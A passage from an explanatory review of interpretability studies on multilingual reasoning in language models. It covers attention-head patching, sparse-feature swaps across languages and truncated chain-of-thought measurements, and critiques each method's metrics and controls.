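$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

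The divergence is zero if the patch changes nothing. For the MLP, the curve of divergence across layers was almost the same for every language pair, with average correlations of 0.99 in Llama and 0.94 in Qwen. The attention curves varied more, so the researchers conclude that attention carries the signal specific to a language pair.

This conclusion depends on the measure. KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. When the measure was instead the change in the score of the model's original top answer, the MLP curves had average correlations of only 0.02 and 0.13, lower than those for attention (0.18 and 0.34). By that measure, the MLP's effect is at least as specific to the language pair as attention's.

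The evidence from individual attention heads is stronger. A head that links the two steps should matter when the model has to find Canada itself, but not when the question already names Canada. Kim and colleagues scored the heads on this basis and found 70 in Llama and 42 in Qwen, out of 5,120 each, that mattered in all five languages. Replacing the output of Llama's 70 heads with an average lowered the typical probability of the right Korean answer from 49% to 6%. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers lowered it only to about 46%.

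They also doubled the output of these heads on questions that the model had answered correctly only in English. The table gives the percentage of failures that this corrected.

| Model | Korean | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish | Random heads, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.0 | 51.5 | 51.7 | 36.9 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.0 | 31.7 | 12.0 | 34.8 | 5.4 |

The change uses nothing from an English run, so a copied answer can't explain the corrections. This supports one conclusion from the letter experiments, that a model can fail in another language even when it has what it needs to answer. The researchers also counted the correct answers that the change spoiled, which the patching study on Italian failures did not do. On 400 questions, half of them originally answered correctly, the change corrected 90 answers and spoiled 22 in Llama. In Qwen, it corrected 57 and spoiled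 24.

Language may still explain little of the difficulty. When Llama could answer both steps separately, it got 35% of the two-step questions right in English and 30 to 35% in the other languages. The sets of items differ between languages, so the comparison is rough, but most failures seem to come from combining two facts, whatever the language.

### Shared heads or separate ones

Kim and colleagues also looked for heads that matter in a single language and found almost no overlap between languages. The average overlap (shared heads divided by heads in either set) was 0.017 in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen. They describe these heads as language-specific circuits.

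*Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) seems to find the opposite. In Qwen2.5 7B, 70% of the ten most important heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. In their account, all languages share the neurons that store facts, but in weaker languages the same heads send information to the wrong neurons. Asked in Italian for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country, the model got Canada as the country and answered "Toronto". When they amplified the "America" neurons tenfold and suppressed the "Canada" ones, it answered "Washington".

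Most of the contradiction arises because Kim and colleagues removed the heads that all languages share before looking for language-specific ones. Before that step, 191 of Llama's 512 top heads were the same in all five languages, while independent choices would have produced almost none. The language-specific sets are also small. Llama has 8 Korean heads and 31 Japanese ones, with 2 in both sets, so the overlap is $2/37 = 0.054$ even though a quarter of the Korean heads are shared. Both studies therefore find a substantial common set of heads.

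The claim that knowledge is never missing is harder to defend. Amplifying "America" supplies the intermediate answer, so it shows that the model can get from America to Washington in Italian, but not that it knew Faris's nationality. Kim and colleagues checked such knowledge in advance. Sun and colleagues also retrained only the 40 most important heads on 2,000 Japanese examples, which raised average accuracy over eight languages from 15.3% to 18.6%. Retraining the 100 lowest-ranked heads instead raised it to 17.6%, about two thirds of that gain. The choice of heads therefore mattered less than the account suggests, and over 80% of the answers were still wrong.

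### Swapping features in written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing produces hundreds of internal states before it answers. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) had five models solve MGSM's school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202 of the 250. This should also remove most of the mistranslated problems that Peter and colleagues found in MGSM. Bogdanov and Huang then fed each model's written reasoning back into it and recorded its internal states.

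They described each state with 128 active sparse features, like those in the Serbian experiment, and counted how many were active in two languages for the same problem. Then they swapped the shared features by giving each one the strength it had in the other language, and left the rest of the state unchanged. The table gives the range over the layers they tested. The last column is the KL divergence per swapped feature, multiplied by 1,000.

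| Model | Features shared (%) | Next token changed by the swap (%) | Disruption per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96 | 18–63 | 8.5–25.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13–51 | 13–38 | 5.0–17.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62 | 17–36 | 8.1–46.3 |
| Phi-3 mini | 1–17 | 5–13 | 2.9–10.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6 | 9–18 | 3.9–18.2 |

Gemma has by far the most shared features, but swapping them changes its next token more often than in most of the other models. This is partly because Gemma has more features to swap, about 115 compared with 7 in Llama. But even per feature, Gemma's states are no more interchangeable than Llama's.

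In a control at Gemma's layer 21, features from a different mathematics problem disrupted the output no more than features from the same problem in another language (8.1 versus 8.8). Much of Gemma's overlap may therefore reflect the general process of solving a problem in writing rather than the content of the specific problem. The most consistently shared features across the models fit that explanation, since many respond to the full stop before the answer or to phrases such as "the answer is".

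Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second set of features to be as similar as possible across languages for the same problem. Similarity rose at nearly every layer of every model, but disruption per feature fell in only 39 of 78 cases. It fell in all 25 Qwen layers and in none of the 16 Gemma layers. The models had not changed, so part of the measured similarity depends on which features a researcher uses to describe their states.

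The experiment didn't swap features between two different English solutions to the same problem. Those solutions would also differ at many points, so the swap would show how much of the disruption comes from language. The same-language control only puts a text's own features back into it, which changes nothing. The researchers also matched tokens by counting back from the end of the reasoning, so the 50th token from the end in German may belong to a different step than the 50th from the end in English.

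### Why similar states need not be interchangeable

Later layers don't use every part of a state equally. If a later layer computes $w \cdot h$ from a state $h$, replacing $h$ with a similar state $h'$ changes the result by $w \cdot (h' - h)$. This change can be large even when $h' - h$ is short, if it lies in a direction that $w$ weights heavily, so two states with a cosine similarity of 0.98 can lead to different answers.

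Feature overlap also ignores how strongly a feature is active. Suppose a feature tracks how many eggs are left in a problem and has a strength of 3 in English and 9 in German. It counts as shared because it is active in both, but swapping the values between languages would change the number of eggs represented. Bogdanov and Huang also used centred kernel alignment, which scores how closely the pattern of similarities between problems in one language matches the pattern in another. If the model stored every problem as $(x, y)$ in English and $(y, x)$ in German, the score would be 1, the maximum, but copying a German state into an English run would put $y$ in the position that holds $x$ in English.

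Letter-based studies that compare states without changing them do not show that the model could use one state in place of another. The alignment scores for Belebele items, for example, show only that the states for matched texts are close together. The patching results are better evidence of interchangeability, but their test is easier to pass than one based on KL divergence. A patched state only has to make a particular one of four letters score highest, while KL divergence measures changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so two states can be interchangeable for choosing B but not for continuing a German sentence.

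### One pass to a letter or a long written argument

A model that answers with a letter straight away makes its choice in a single pass through its layers. A model that reasons first makes many passes and reads its own text in each new one. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, measured how much difference this makes by cutting the reasoning short and asking for the answer at once. They combined the results into a score:

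$$\int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

Here $a(r)$ is the accuracy when the model sees a fraction $r$ of its reasoning, and $g(r)$ is the share of those correct answers that already appear in the visible part. A high score means the model can often answer correctly before its reasoning states the answer.

For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the score on MGSM was 0.53 in English and 0.30 in Swahili. On competition problems from AIME, it was 0.06 and 0.00. With no written reasoning, the model solved about a fifth of the MGSM problems in English, French and Chinese. Memory explains some of these correct answers. When the researchers changed a number in English problems that the model had solved without reasoning, it still gave the old answer in 32% of cases, although the old answer was still correct after about a tenth of the edits across languages.

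The logit lens showed the correct answer rising through the layers in much the same way in every language. This fits the letter experiments, in which the choice also reached the last token at similar depths. But on the harder problems the model rarely had the answer before writing it out, so the states at the end of a short prompt can't show how the model reaches it.

Writing in another language also adds errors. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), conceptual mistakes made up 28% of the errors when models reasoned in Telugu and 14% when they reasoned in English about Telugu questions. In languages with little training text, some models got stuck repeating themselves and never reached an answer. A 7-billion-parameter model that reasoned in English beat a 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned in another language.

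The swaps by Bogdanov and Huang don't test these decisions either. They replayed a fixed text, so an altered state could change the model's prediction of the next token but not the later steps in the text. To find out whether a swap changes the decision, researchers would have to let the model continue writing from the altered state and check its final answer. They would need several samples per problem because written reasoning varies between attempts.
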